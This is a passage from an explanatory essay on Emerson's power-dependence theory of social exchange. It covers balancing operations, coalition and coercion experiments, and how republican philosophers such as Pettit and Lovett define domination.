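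The contests are fairly consistent with Emerson's broader claim that people have less power when their partners have better alternatives. GPI-R, which won, divides gains in the same way as equal dependence but estimates the alternatives differently. It would also predict a smaller share for B if her chance of a deal fell. The contests did not test Emerson's claim about value.

A defender of equal dependence could say that an inner person could get 16 points but settles for 13.6 because she is generous or has had only a few rounds to discover her strength. That defence needs separate evidence, such as an experiment in which inner people are told to hold out for 16 and usually get it.

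## How unequal relations move back towards balance

Emerson called changes that reduce a power imbalance *balancing operations*. He expected people on the weaker side of a relation to look for a new partner, join forces with others who are also doing badly, or find something else to care about. People outside the laboratory can often do these things. Experimenters who compare theories of exchange, however, usually keep the network fixed for the whole session. Participants who keep getting 4 points out of 24 have none of these options.

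### Four ways to reduce an imbalance

If B needs A more than A needs B, A has the power advantage. The imbalance shrinks if B's dependence falls or A's rises. Since each party's dependence has two factors, value and availability, this can happen in four ways.

Emerson illustrated these changes with his earlier example of playmates. A and B had only each other to play with until C moved in and made friends with A. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate B. B would go without a playmate more often, and A would notice that B now agreed to most of his suggestions. The table gives a possible example of each change that could restore the balance.

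| Operation | What changes | Example | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | B cares less about what A offers | B loses interest in playing with other children | Falls |
| New sources | B can get it more easily elsewhere | B makes friends with C, or with somebody new | Falls |
| Status-giving | A cares more about what B offers | B admires A, who comes to enjoy the admiration | Rises |
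| Coalition | A has fewer alternatives to B | B and C agree to play with A only on joint terms | Rises |

The last column follows from the definitions. Withdrawal and new sources weaken the tie between A and B because they make B need A less. Status-giving and coalition strengthen it because they make A need B more.

Emerson thought B would probably lose interest in play if circumstances blocked the other three operations. He gave no other rule for which operation to expect, and said that any prediction must be based on the conditions of the particular case.

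### Status in a group of five

Emerson explained status-giving with an imaginary group of five people, treating the group as one party and each member as the other. He assumed that all five start out with an equal desire for what the group offers, and that the members the group values most are also welcome in other groups. These members therefore need the group least.

| Member | Group's dependence on the member | Member's dependence at the start | After status-giving | After withdrawal |
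|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At the start, A has a power advantage of 4 over the group, while the group has an advantage of 4 over E. Emerson called this arrangement precarious because the least dependent members will leave first, and they are the ones the group needs most. The group can keep A and B by giving them prestige, which many people value highly and which the others can give with little sacrifice. Once A and B depend on their standing, the group has as much power over them as they have over it.

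D and E still need the group more than it needs them. If they lose interest, as in the last column, all five relations are balanced. Emerson expected this final stage only in groups with very little turnover. If newcomers keep arriving at the bottom, the group may never get past the middle stage, and its junior members will keep striving for status.

The members of the balanced group are far from equal. Each member's mutual dependence with the group, the average of the two scores, starts at 3 but ends at 5 for A and 1 for E. A is honoured and closely tied to the group, while E hardly belongs to it.

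Status-giving may work less well when the stronger party has been using its power. According to *Power, Status, and Collective Action* (2003), power and status tend to go together, but researchers have had difficulty showing that people can use power to gain status, possibly because others react badly to power use. If so, B will be least willing to admire A when A is demanding the most. The same chapter suggests philanthropy as a way for powerful people to soften these reactions. A factory owner who pays for a hospital may win back some of the respect he lost by paying low wages, and if he comes to want that respect, the town has some power over him.

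### Learning to mind less

Emerson distinguished the four balancing operations from cost reduction, in which the weaker party comes to find the stronger one's demands easier to bear. In his example, a young woman with a strict upbringing badly wants to date, and the man who occasionally takes her out is also seeing others. He discovers his advantage and makes sexual advances that conflict with her values. She might revise those values, which would make this demand less painful but leave her just as exposed to the next one. She might instead give up dating and pursue a career, a form of withdrawal that would reduce his power over her.

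Emerson also saw cost reduction in firms that make their plants more efficient and in children who adopt their parents' rules as their own. In the case of the firm, cost reduction can leave the weaker party more exposed. Suppose a supplier spends $9 making a part and sells it for $10 to its only possible customer. The customer demands a price of $9, and the supplier keeps its $1 profit by cutting its costs to $8. The supplier still has no other customer, and at the old price, losing this one would now cost it $2 of profit per part instead of $1. The customer can therefore push the price down by almost another dollar.

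### Finding another partner or bargaining together

B and C can become less vulnerable to A by dealing with each other or by forming a coalition. Emerson admitted that the two arrangements might look much alike, but he thought the difference was important. When B and C play together, A is not involved and is just another child either of them could play with. In a coalition, B and C act as a single party when they deal with A.

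The table shows how different the results can be in the standard experiment, where each pool has 24 points and each person can make one deal per round. The figures are average points per round.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C can deal only with A | nearly 24 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| B and C can also deal with each other | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B and C bargain with A as one | 12 | 6 | 6 |

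When B and C can also deal with each other, there are three possible pairs, but only one pair can deal in any round. If all pairs deal equally often and split the points evenly, each person gets 12 points in two rounds out of three, an average of 8 per round. If B and C bargain as a single party, neither side has anyone else to deal with. An even split then gives A 12 points and leaves 12 for B and C to share.

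A therefore loses more from the new link than from the coalition. B and C do better on average with the link, though each gets nothing in a third of the rounds.

The link helps only if B and C have something worthwhile to offer each other. If their pool held just 8 points, an even split would give them 4 each, and A could win either one over by offering slightly more than 4. The home builders who all need loans from one agency cannot lend to each other, so they have to attract another lender or approach the agency together.

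Weaker people who look for new partners outside the network can overshoot balance or pass their weakness on to somebody else. Suppose B finds a new partner, D, which turns the network into a line, C – A – B – D. A and B are now equally strong, but C and D are weaker than their partners. Emerson noted that lengthening a network in this way balances some of its relations but not the whole. If C then finds a new partner too, A is in the middle of a line of five. B and C now have the advantage over A, who used to exploit them, and also over their new partners.

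Emerson's example of dependence spread over several people came from the Hopi, a Native American people whom Dorothy Eggan described in *American Anthropologist* in 1943. Hopi children had many "mothers" in the extended family, and Emerson thought this removed much of the conflict that arises when a child depends heavily on its parents. He did not claim that the Hopi developed the custom to balance power. The case therefore shows how a custom can prevent a severe imbalance, but it is weaker evidence that people respond to an imbalance by looking for new sources of what they need.

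### Experiments on coalitions

In 1984, Karen Cook and Mary Gillmore tested whether weak people would unite if they had the chance. Neuhofer and colleagues describe the design, in which three people formed a network where some deals were worth more than others. This made one person stronger, and the two weaker ones could choose to form a coalition. Imbalance led them to unite, and more severe imbalance made this more likely. The strong person and the coalition then divided the profit almost equally. As in the table, if the coalition members share their portion equally, each still gets about half as much as the strong person.

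The gain from uniting is a simpler explanation for the coalitions than the tensions of imbalance, to which Emerson would have attributed them. Suppose A deals with B and C in turn and gives whichever she deals with 8 points. B and C then average 4 points a round each, and would gain 2 by joining a coalition that paid each of them 6 a round. If A gives only 2 points, they average 1 and would gain 5. The less A gives them, the more they gain by uniting, so they might unite more often even if they felt no resentment.

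According to a grant summary in Grantome, previous experiments ruled out coalitions by letting people communicate only with those they were bargaining with. The project it describes also extends Emerson's model, which covered only weak parties who share a partner. The two people at the ends of the five-person line have no partner in common, but both would benefit if they and the person in the middle stopped outbidding each other.

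However, a coalition can help only if its members have something to gain by uniting. *The Structural Embeddedness of Collective Goods* reports new experiments in which coalitions could win a benefit in some types of exchange network but not in others. For example, two farms that compete to supply a café can unite to stop undercutting each other. But if the café needs all the eggs that both farms produce, neither risks losing its sale to the other, so uniting gains them nothing. Suppose each farm divides a separate pool of 24 points with the café and gets 12. If the farms combine the pools and split the 48 points evenly with the café, they get 24 together, which is still 12 each.

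### Why the weak often fail to unite

The coalition of B and C is fragile because A can offer one of them better terms. If A offers B 7 points to deal alone, B gets one point more than in the coalition, A gets 17 instead of 12, and C gets nothing. In the next round, C has a reason to offer A a better deal, as excluded bargainers do in Bonacich's simulation, and A will soon take nearly everything again. B and C would both do better by holding out, but each has to worry that the other will accept first.

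In *Selective Incentives in an Apex Game*, a 1984 experiment, Pamela Oliver tested whether selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments aimed at individual members of a group, affected how likely weak players were to act together. The weak players could either compete for an alliance with a strong player or form an alliance without the strong player, which required all of them to join. The results confirmed her predictions.

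A coalition can also fail because it leaves people out. If A has a third weak partner, D, outside the coalition, A can ignore B and C and deal with D instead, giving D almost nothing in return. To restore balance, the coalition must include everyone who could replace its members.

Including everyone is harder if outsiders get the benefits without paying for them. Suppose a union wins a $1,000 raise for a whole workforce and charges its members $300. Members gain $700 and non-members gain $1,000. Some workers may stay out to save the $300, and others may refuse to join because they think the arrangement is unfair. The economists McEvoy and Stranlund examined the fairness motive in laboratory experiments on public goods and found that coalitions that would have been profitable for their members formed less often when free-riding non-members did much better than members. Some people may therefore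 turn down a gain for themselves to avoid giving others a larger one.

To overcome free riding, somebody has to organise the people who might contribute. Marwell, Oliver and Prahl, in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, argue that this depends on how many ties the group has, how concentrated those ties are in a few individuals, and how much it costs to communicate through them. Borrowers who share a lender are at a disadvantage in all three respects, since they may never have met and the only person connected to them all is the lender, who has no wish to organise them.

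Emerson counted the organisation of labour as an example of coalition. Workers can get round some of these obstacles, as members of the United Auto Workers did when they occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, in the winter of 1936–37. An employer can often defeat an ordinary strike by hiring replacements, so the strikers need the support of nearly everyone who could do their jobs. Only a minority of General Motors workers took part in the Flint strike, but by staying inside they stopped the company from running the plants with replacements. After about six weeks, General Motors recognised the union as the bargaining agent for its members.

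Monthly Review's *An Exchange* says of this kind of leverage, "If workers withhold their labor, production stops." This is true only if the employer cannot find other workers, and the occupation prevented the employer from finding any.

### Countermoves by the stronger party

Emerson wrote mainly about what reduces an imbalance, but the stronger party, A, can try to preserve or increase it by doing the opposite of each balancing operation. A can make B want A's benefits more, as the king did when he taught his nobles to value titles. A can close off B's other sources of those benefits, for example with an employment contract that forbids B to work for a rival. A can also learn to do without what B provides, or find more people who provide it.

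In 1992, the sociologist Robert Leik proposed a theory in which strong parties in a network cut the links between their partners, and weak parties try to add links. Leik stressed that both sides need good information and the shrewdness to use it, since otherwise neither will see what a new link would do for them.

The strong party also has an advantage in such a contest. If A breaks the link between B and C in the 24-point example, A's average rises from 8 points to nearly 24, while B and C lose almost 8 each. A would therefore spend up to about 16 points a round to break the link. B and C together have just as much reason to defend it, but each would prefer that the other spent the points needed to do so.

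### Is imbalance unstable?

Emerson claimed that an unbalanced relation is unstable because it encourages the stronger party to use its power, which sets off cost reduction and balancing. The standard experiment produces long runs of unequal deals, but these do not refute his claim. The experimenter fixes the network and the points, and usually prevents coalitions, so participants have almost no way to carry out a balancing operation.

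Lawler and Yoon's 1998 experiment is a better test because participants could all deal with one another towards the end. Partners with equal power kept seeking each other out. In unequal relations, the stronger people also kept approaching their old partners, but the weaker ones tried to deal with people who had not exploited them. This is new-source balancing, and it suggests that people may seek new partners out of resentment, without the strategic understanding that Leik thought necessary.

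*Power Processes in Bargaining*, a theoretical article, proposes that parties with unequal power use more hostile tactics and fewer conciliatory ones than parties with equal power. This hostility could break up a relation, but it could also continue for years without changing either side's alternatives.

The main difficulty with Emerson's claim is that it fits almost any outcome. If the weaker party rebels, joins a rival or gives up, that counts as balancing. Lifelong submission also fits, because it counts as cost reduction, which Emerson said tends to deepen and stabilise relations. He also set no time limit, so an observer who finds the same imbalance after fifty years cannot tell whether the claim is false or the balancing has yet to happen.

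Emerson's later work with Cook also gives a reason to expect unequal terms to last. Once A and B reach the equal-dependence split, neither can push for more, so the terms can stay the same until their alternatives change. On this account, using power leads to a stable inequality, and B needs another reason to change the relation, such as resentment or a chance to do better elsewhere.

We can still test the narrower claim that, among people with the same opportunities to find new partners or unite, those in more unequal relations should do so more often. Cook and Gillmore's results support this claim for coalitions. We cannot use them to predict what happens when the stronger party also controls those opportunities, as an employer does if he can dismiss anyone who talks about forming a union.

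## Threats, punishment and power left unused

We can say that an employer who dismisses union organisers withholds a benefit, because he stops paying them, or that he punishes them, because he leaves them worse off than before. In *The Bases of Social Power*, French and Raven treat dismissal as punishment. Their example of reward power is a bonus for extra output, and they class the ability to fire a worker who produces too little as coercive power. Emerson's definition of dependence does not separate the two, because in both cases the worker wants money that the employer can grant or refuse.

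Emerson claimed that dependence covers most if not all of French and Raven's list. Besides reward and coercion, the list includes expert power, which comes from special knowledge, and referent power, which comes from identifying with someone. Dependence covers both fairly well. A patient needs a doctor's knowledge and may not find it elsewhere, and an admirer has few substitutes for the person he admires.

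The remaining item, legitimate power, fits less easily. French and Raven imagine a supervisor who orders his workers to raise their output from 100 to 115 pieces a day. One worker keeps producing 115 when the supervisor goes away, because he has come to feel obliged to obey. He is not obeying to get anything the supervisor could withhold. Emerson treated legitimacy as the product of a coalition, in which group members form norms and hold one another to them. On this account, the worker would depend more on his colleagues' approval than on the supervisor. That may explain why he obeys when his colleagues are watching, but not why he would obey if nobody could find out.

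### What a robber's victim depends on

Suppose a robber points a gun at a woman in an empty street and demands her purse. By Emerson's definition, she depends heavily on him, because she wants to stay alive and only he can decide not to shoot. The theory correctly predicts that he can make her hand over the purse. But a minute earlier she needed nothing from him, and she would be better off if he had never appeared.

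Baldwin (1978), in *Power and Social Exchange*, compared the robber with a physician who tells a patient he will die within a year unless he can pay for an expensive operation. Either could say "your money or your life". The table gives invented scores of 100 for keeping both life and money, 90 for keeping only life and 0 for death.

| Person making the choice | If the other party did not exist | If the person refuses to pay | If the person pays |
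|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's patient | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Robber's victim | 100 | 0 | 90 |

The patient and the victim each gain 90 by paying rather than refusing, so on that baseline they are equally dependent. Compared with what would have happened without the other party, the patient still gains 90 but the victim loses 10. The choice of baseline therefore determines whether the victim depends on the robber. Emerson did not have to choose one for the builder and the loan agency, because a builder who refuses the agency's terms is no worse off than if the agency did not exist.

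The same test applies to the employer. If he only dismisses the organisers, they are roughly where they would be if he had never hired them, so he has withheld a benefit. If he also persuades other firms not to hire them, he has made them worse off than they would be without him. French and Raven instead compared the outcome with the worker's current position, so they classed even a simple dismissal as coercion.

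To predict what the robber's victim will do, we should measure her dependence by how much worse off she would be if she refused than if she paid, since she has to choose between the two. But this baseline gives absurd results for Emerson's measure of cohesion, the average of the two dependences. If her dependence on the robber is 90 and the robber's dependence on her for the purse is 50, the average is 70, which implies a close relation even though she would run away if she could. French and Raven expected people to be drawn towards those who reward them and driven away from those who punish them. Researchers who include threats in a dependence score should therefore leave them out when measuring cohesion.

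### Baldwin's defence and its limits

Blau wanted to keep exchange and coercion apart. He argued that we should not confuse a customer who pays a jeweller for a ring with a gangster who takes the ring at gunpoint. Baldwin replied that we can still distinguish rewards from punishments without having a separate theory for each.

A common objection to Baldwin's view is that exchange is voluntary, while coercion makes people act against their will. He answered that people can't say what they are willing to do until they know the terms. Few professors, he thought, would work on an assembly line for three dollars an hour, but few would refuse a million. A robber likewise changes the terms on which his victim can keep her purse. On this view, he mainly changes what she wants to do, given her options, rather than making her act against her will.

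Baldwin also suggested that robbery seems unlike a trade partly because it happens quickly. The victim still expects to live, so an offer of her life does not seem generous. Hijackers and prison-camp guards hold people long enough that they start to expect death, and some captives have reportedly thanked their guards for letting them live. This account explains the gratitude, but it makes the baseline depend on what people have come to expect. A captor could then turn a threat into a favour just by keeping it up. To know how much worse off captivity has made the prisoners, we have to compare their position with what it would be if nobody had captured them.

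Baldwin accepted that exchange does not cover every use of power. If A secretly turns up the heating so that B takes off a sweater, A has influenced B without offering or withholding anything in return. Plain force is a more serious exception. A robber who snatches a purse has overcome his victim's resistance, so he has power over her by Emerson's 1962 definition. But he does not need her to agree, so it makes no difference how much she wants to live or who else could protect her. He has power over her without her depending on him, so Emerson's equation of power with dependence is false.

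Even where the victim hands over the purse, a critic can object that the robber's threat creates the dependence he exploits. Emerson wrote that power is based on dependence, but the victim depends on the robber only because he can already hurt her. To learn who could rob whom, we would find out who had guns rather than what each person needed.

Emerson's idea of availability is still useful after a threat. French and Raven noted that a threat gives people a reason to leave, so the person making it must also stop them from leaving. They measured the strength of a threat by the size of the punishment, multiplied by how much obedience reduces the chance of receiving it. Suppose a gangster threatens to start a fire that would cost a shopkeeper $100,000. She thinks the chance of a fire is 60 per cent if she refuses to pay and 10 per cent if she pays. If she cares only about her average loss, she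 will pay up to $50,000. If she thinks the chance is 60 per cent either way, she has no reason to pay.

If she could move out of the gangster's reach for $20,000, she would pay him no more than $10,000, because paying would still leave her with a one-in-ten risk of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $10,000. A dependence calculation can therefore give the most the gangster can extort, but only if it includes his ability to burn down the shop.

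### Why participants seldom punished

Exchange theorists had mostly left punishment out of their work. In *Punishment and coercion*, a chapter of *Coercive Power in Social Exchange*, Molm (1997) writes that Homans and Blau excluded it explicitly and Emerson implicitly. Baldwin says that Homans did include it, in a 1974 analysis of the robber's demand as an exchange.

Molm spent ten years running experiments on reward and punishment. In the first phase, which she describes in *The early research*, she compared networks that gave people equivalent power to reward and to punish. She then built and tested a theory to explain why the two kinds of power had such different effects. In the networks that interested her most, everybody could both reward and punish, so anyone who punished a partner risked retaliation.

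The power to punish had only weak effects in these networks, and Molm traced this to how rarely participants in any position used it, even when they had a strong incentive to. Those at a disadvantage in exchanging rewards could have used punishment to get more from their partners, but few did. The punishment that did occur tailed off before it could influence anyone.

Part of her explanation, in *The structural determination of power use*, is that people can use an advantage in rewards without intending to. In the five-person line, an E who deals with her F leaves D without a deal, which gives him a reason to make a better offer even if she did not mean to put pressure on him. Punishment is not a by-product of dealing with somebody else, so a person who wants to coerce a partner has to decide to punish him, and do it consistently enough for him to connect the punishment with his own failure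 to give.

Molm tested this by creating conditions in which a structural advantage led people to use whichever kind of power they had. Rewards and punishments then had equal effects on who got what. This supports Emerson's hope that one framework could cover both. But Emerson also assumed that people who have an advantage will use it, and Molm found this to be true only of rewards.

The rest of her explanation, in *Dependence and risk*, is that fear of loss discourages people from using power deliberately, especially the power to punish. Suppose B gets 4 points a round from A and thinks that punishing A might raise this to 6. If punishment makes A stop giving, B loses all 4. B would gain on average only if punishment had more than a two-in-three chance of working. If a lost point bothers B twice as much as a gained point pleases him, the chance must be more than four in five.

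The people with the most to gain from coercion are often in B's position. They get poor terms because they depend on their partner, and that dependence also makes it dangerous to anger the partner. In *The effects of coercion*, Molm lists dependence as a constraint on coercion, separate from fear of loss and norms of fairness. When she removed the risk of retaliation, participants used coercion more and it worked better.

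We should be careful about applying these findings to armed groups or governments. Laboratory participants can take points from one another but cannot imprison anyone, and in most of Molm's networks their victims could retaliate. A secret police force has much less to fear from the people it arrests. Her experiment without retaliation comes closest to that situation, and its results give no reason to expect restraint.

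### When both sides can punish

Fear of retaliation could also make people safer when both sides can do more harm. Edward Lawler and Samuel Bacharach developed this idea as *bilateral deterrence theory* in their work on bargaining. If two parties are equally able to hurt each other, and that ability grows, each has more to fear from starting a fight and less reason to expect the other to start one. *Conflict spiral theory* predicts instead that people with more means of punishing each other will do so more often, as each responds to what the other does or might do.

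Lawler, Ford and Blegen (1988), in *Coercive Capability in Conflict*, tested deterrence theory and spiral theory on pairs of bargainers who could exchange offers, threaten each other and carry out punishments. Deterrence theory predicts more punishment in unequal pairs than in equal ones, and spiral theory predicts less. Two experiments supported deterrence theory and generally contradicted spiral theory.

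These results may be consistent with Molm's finding that an advantage in punishing power does not lead people to use it, because punishment could be more common in unequal pairs than in equal ones and still be rare in both. Her participants also had more at stake than the terms of one bargain, because a partner they punished might stop rewarding them.

Subtracting one party's capacity to punish from the other's leaves out how much damage each can do, which matters if deterrence theory is right. Subtracting one party's dependence from the other's has a similar problem. Two neighbours who could each do $10 of damage to the other are as evenly matched as two who could each do $10,000, but the second pair have much more reason to be careful. Baldwin made a similar point about the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought each had successfully deterred the other, so it was odd to say that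 neither had power over the other because their nuclear threats were equal.

Equal weapons deter less if whoever strikes first can disarm the other side. Abbink (2019) reports an experiment in which two players could buy weapons in each round. The player with more weapons could pay to attack, which destroyed nearly all of the victim's earning potential and any ability to strike back. A balance of power was still effective in keeping the peace. Trade that benefited both players made an attack less likely but did not necessarily stop them from spending money on an arms race.

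There is also evidence against deterrence. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* lists Lawler's and Molm's experiments among those in which the capacity for coercion, or its use, deterred aggression, but adds that empirical studies disagree. Aggression can provoke revenge as well as fear, and a researcher who knows only how much damage each side could do cannot tell which will happen.

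### Taking less than one could

People also hold back from using power when threats are not involved. Cook and Emerson found in 1978 that strong participants used their advantage less once everybody knew what the others were earning. In an experiment reported in *Power in negotiated and reciprocal exchange* (1999), Molm, Peterson and Takahashi found that people with better alternatives tend to take less when they exchange favours than when they bargain. The results supported their general reasoning but only some of their specific predictions.

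Neuhofer and colleagues also report that the strong participants gained more from their more dependent partners when they bargained, but more from their less dependent partners when they exchanged favours. Emerson would have expected the result for bargaining. The result for favours is harder to reconcile with his theory, because it implies that the most dependent partner does not always give the most.

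People may show this restraint because someone who returns only one favour in three risks losing her friend's favours without learning why. Restraint can also earn trust. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, found that signs of a partner's trustworthiness increased trust more in reciprocal exchange than in negotiated exchange, where a binding agreement gives people less chance to show that they can be trusted.

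The weaker party may also be slower to object. In *Conflict and Fairness in Social Exchange*, Molm, Collett and Schaefer (2006) randomly assigned 40 students to one of four forms of exchange, with computer-simulated partners who produced comparable inequality in each. One group negotiated, while the other three exchanged benefits without negotiating, under rules that made the conflict of interest progressively easier to see. The clearer the conflict, the less fair the exchange seemed. But even under the rules most like negotiation, participants gave to unfair partners far more often than negotiators made agreements with them. Each group had only ten people, so the size of these differences is not very reliable. Still, the study suggests that a strong party could exploit a friend for longer than a bargaining partner.

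### Advantage without threats

In his doctoral dissertation, *Interorganizational influence processes in market channels*, Gundlach found that the ratio between two firms' power did not predict how they tried to influence each other. He was testing whether a firm puts more pressure on its partner as its power advantage grows. Teams of business students ran manufacturers and distributors in a simulated marketing channel, a game called Market Place. Gundlach measured a firm's dependence on a partner by the share of its contribution margin (sales revenue minus the costs that vary with sales) that came from that partner. He and Ernest Cadotte also used a simulated channel in *Exchange Interdependence and Interfirm Interaction*.

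Gundlach suspected that the ratio was the problem because it did not measure how much power the firms had. Shares of 40 and 20 per cent, for example, give the same ratio as shares of 4 and 2 per cent. His result is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

A stronger firm may make no threats because it does not need to. A distributor who knows that the manufacturer could easily replace him may accept a low margin without being threatened. To tell whether the manufacturer is holding back, we have to look at the terms as well as the threats. If the terms are close to the worst the distributor would accept given his alternatives, the manufacturer is using its power without threats. If they are much better for him than that, the manufacturer is probably showing restraint, or does not know how strong it is.

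Cost is another reason to leave power unused. In *Unexercised Channel Power Related to the Costs*, Richardson and Swan found that firms in the brewing industry made less use of the more costly sources of power. Baldwin cites the political scientist Jack Nagel on the same point. To get B to do something, A may have to watch B, pay him or punish him. A robber has to commit a crime. A researcher could subtract these costs from A's expected gain, but a dependence score does not include them, because they depend on A's methods as well as on B's needs.

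Suppose a mill owner pays $20 an hour, and his workers could earn the equivalent of $15 elsewhere after the cost of moving. He could cut their pay by almost $5 before they would do better by leaving. If he posts armed guards on the only road out of the valley, he can cut it further, even though the workers' wants and the wages at other mills have not changed. If he is fond of his workers, or worried about a strike, he may not cut it at all. The $5 is an estimate of what he could extract by threatening to withhold their jobs, not of the most he could take by force or how much he will choose to take.

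## When a power imbalance counts as domination

Suppose the mill owner is fond of his workers and never cuts their pay. They live well, but only as long as he stays fond of them. Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic, think these workers lack freedom even if he is kind to them all their lives, and call this condition *domination*.

Philip Pettit, who helped revive the idea of domination, defines it in terms of interference. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he says that A interferes with B's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A dominates B in that choice if A can interfere more or less at will. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks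 freely only because he permits it, so Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty.

Republican theorists call the employer's power *arbitrary*. Pettit uses the word to mean that nothing checks the power, and he warns against reading it as a moral judgment. An employer may have a good reason for everything he does and still have arbitrary power.

Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects a person's basic liberties, such as managing her own affairs, choosing her company or moving house. In his view, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere.

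Frank Lovett, who works in the same tradition, describes domination in *Domination and Distributive Justice* (2009) as roughly the arbitrary power that some people or groups hold over others who depend on them. In a 2010 book, he sets three conditions for it: the weaker party depends on the relation, the stronger party has more power, and that power is arbitrary. He measures dependency by how much the weaker party would lose by leaving.

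### Counting one fact twice

Lovett's dependency is close to Emerson's dependence, since what a worker would lose by leaving reflects both how much she wants what the job provides and how easily she could get it elsewhere. If Emerson was right that the employer's power comes from her dependence, dependency and imbalance are not separate quantities, because the imbalance is the worker's dependence minus the employer's.

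The table shows what happens if a researcher scores both conditions and adds them up.

| Relation | B's dependence on A | A's dependence on B | Imbalance in A's favour | B's dependence plus imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer (A) and worker (B) | 8 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, but the worker needs the job more | 9 | 2 | 7 | 16 |
| The same, but the employer needs the worker less | 8 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
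| Two business partners | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The imbalance rises by one point whether the worker needs the job one point more or the employer needs her one point less. The total rises by two points in the first case but only one in the second, because her need enters the sum twice.

This is not Lovett's error, because he gave a list of conditions, not a formula. But his theory of justice also requires amounts of domination. BIEN's notice of *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2012) quotes his view that a just society minimises the "expected sum total domination" of its members. Suppose a government can either pay workers' moving costs, which lowers their dependence by a point each, or make them harder to replace, which raises their employers' dependence by a point. Both policies reduce each imbalance by one point, but the total in the table would fall twice as much with the moving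 grants because it counts the workers' dependence twice. There may be other reasons to prefer the grants.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Domination* (2018) raises the same doubt about whether power and exit costs are "really separate conditions". The best reply is that a person may depend heavily on someone who depends just as heavily on her. The business partners in the table would each lose 8 by splitting up, so neither has an advantage despite their dependency. On Emerson's account, however, any imbalance does require dependency, because nobody can have an advantage over a person who doesn't depend on him at all. A researcher therefore needs to record each party's dependence only once to assess both conditions.

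Lovett could also reply that some power, like that of a robber who snatches a purse, does not come from dependence. Measuring the imbalance then captures something that measuring the victim's dependency does not. But if a man uses his guns to stop his neighbour moving away, the guns also increase her dependency by making it harder for her to leave, so a researcher who scores both imbalance and dependency will count the guns twice.

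### Can equals dominate each other?

Lovett later dropped the condition of unequal power. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this change to Andreas Schmidt, who argued in 2018 that two people can dominate each other. In Schmidt's example, everyone in a lawless Wild West town is a superb shot, and whoever fires first kills the other and goes unpunished. They all have equal power, but each is at the mercy of all the others.

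Dropping the imbalance condition removes the double counting, but the difference between two people's dependences is then no longer a guide to domination. Two people who could each ruin the other would have zero imbalance, yet Schmidt's argument implies that both could be dominated.

MacRae answers in *Does domination require unequal power?* that this would change the concept more than most of its users would accept. We could no longer say that domination makes people subordinates or denies them equal status. The concept would also no longer identify what seems wrong with a kindly slave master or a benevolent despot, which was a large part of its appeal. MacRae adds that people in Schmidt's town could not complain of being unable to look others in the eye. That point is weaker, because Pettit's test covers fear as well as deference, and everyone in the town has good reason to be afraid.

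The gunslingers are also a poor model for mutual dependence, because whoever draws first need not fear retaliation. If one business partner withholds his work, the other can still withhold hers. Her power over him therefore checks his, and relations like theirs are less likely to involve arbitrary power than relations between gunslingers.

### Dependence on many employers

The ease of leaving any one employer may also be a misleading measure of domination. Suppose ten mills in a valley compete for workers. Each worker depends little on any particular owner, but she can't earn a living without working for one of them. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when they can easily leave a particular firm, and even when an unconditional income would let them give up employment altogether.

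Emerson's theory can treat the ten owners as one party, since he allowed groups to be actors. But the group has this power only if its members can withhold jobs together. Pettit similarly distinguishes a group that can interfere now from people who only might form one. In his example, you enter a café full of hostile racists. They dominate you if each of them knows that the others would back him in telling you to leave. Mill owners likewise dominate workers if they know that everyone will honour a blacklist, but not if they poach each other's workers.

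Some republicans would still object to an economy that obliges people to find a boss. They call this structural domination. A score for pairs of parties cannot measure it, because their objection is to the whole arrangement, not to what any particular employer could do.

### Power that nobody uses

Emerson and the republicans agree that power can exist without anyone using it, so a researcher who looks only at the wages the mill owner pays will miss any power he has but doesn't use. They differ over power that its holder doesn't know about. Pettit holds that an agent must be aware of its means of interfering to dominate, though its victim need not be. Emerson set no such condition for power. When the hotel began buying fish from the first skipper, the second gained power over the restaurant before he heard the news, but on Pettit's account he could not dominate it until he found out. A dependence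 score will therefore include some power that Pettit would count only as a possibility of domination.

Some critics object to counting unused power. The political theorist Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but, as everyone knows, only beats up black children. Under both Emerson's definition and the republican one, he has the same power over all the smaller children, yet it seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can answer that the white children are safe only until he changes his mind, and that the black children suffer violence as well as domination. This is a fair answer if domination is one evil among several, but it means we can't tell who is most in danger from either a dependence score or a finding of domination.

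Niko Kolodny thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking as somebody's inferior. Pettit objects, using the example of Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were all that was wrong, Pettit argues, Torvald's goodwill would be enough to fix it. Pettit wants the law to take the power away, and Emerson's theory gives him some support, since Torvald's goodwill doesn't give Nora an alternative to the marriage.

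### What the dean may ask for

A dependence score does not show what the stronger party is allowed to demand. Suppose a worker would lose $5 an hour by changing jobs, and would give up $4 an hour to be free to talk about politics. Her employer could use her dependence to cut her wage by $4 an hour or to keep her quiet. She minds the two demands equally, but only the demand for silence clearly restricts a basic liberty. If a law forbade employers to dismiss people for their opinions, he could no longer use her dependence to keep her quiet, though she would still lose $5 an hour by leaving.

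Emerson dealt with limits of this kind in his account of authority. In his example, a dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty back the demand. If the dean used sanctions to make the professor polish the dean's private car, they would side with the professor. Emerson concluded that authority is power that a coalition has limited and directed. The faculty commissions the dean to act for it, so he has both a right and a duty to govern.

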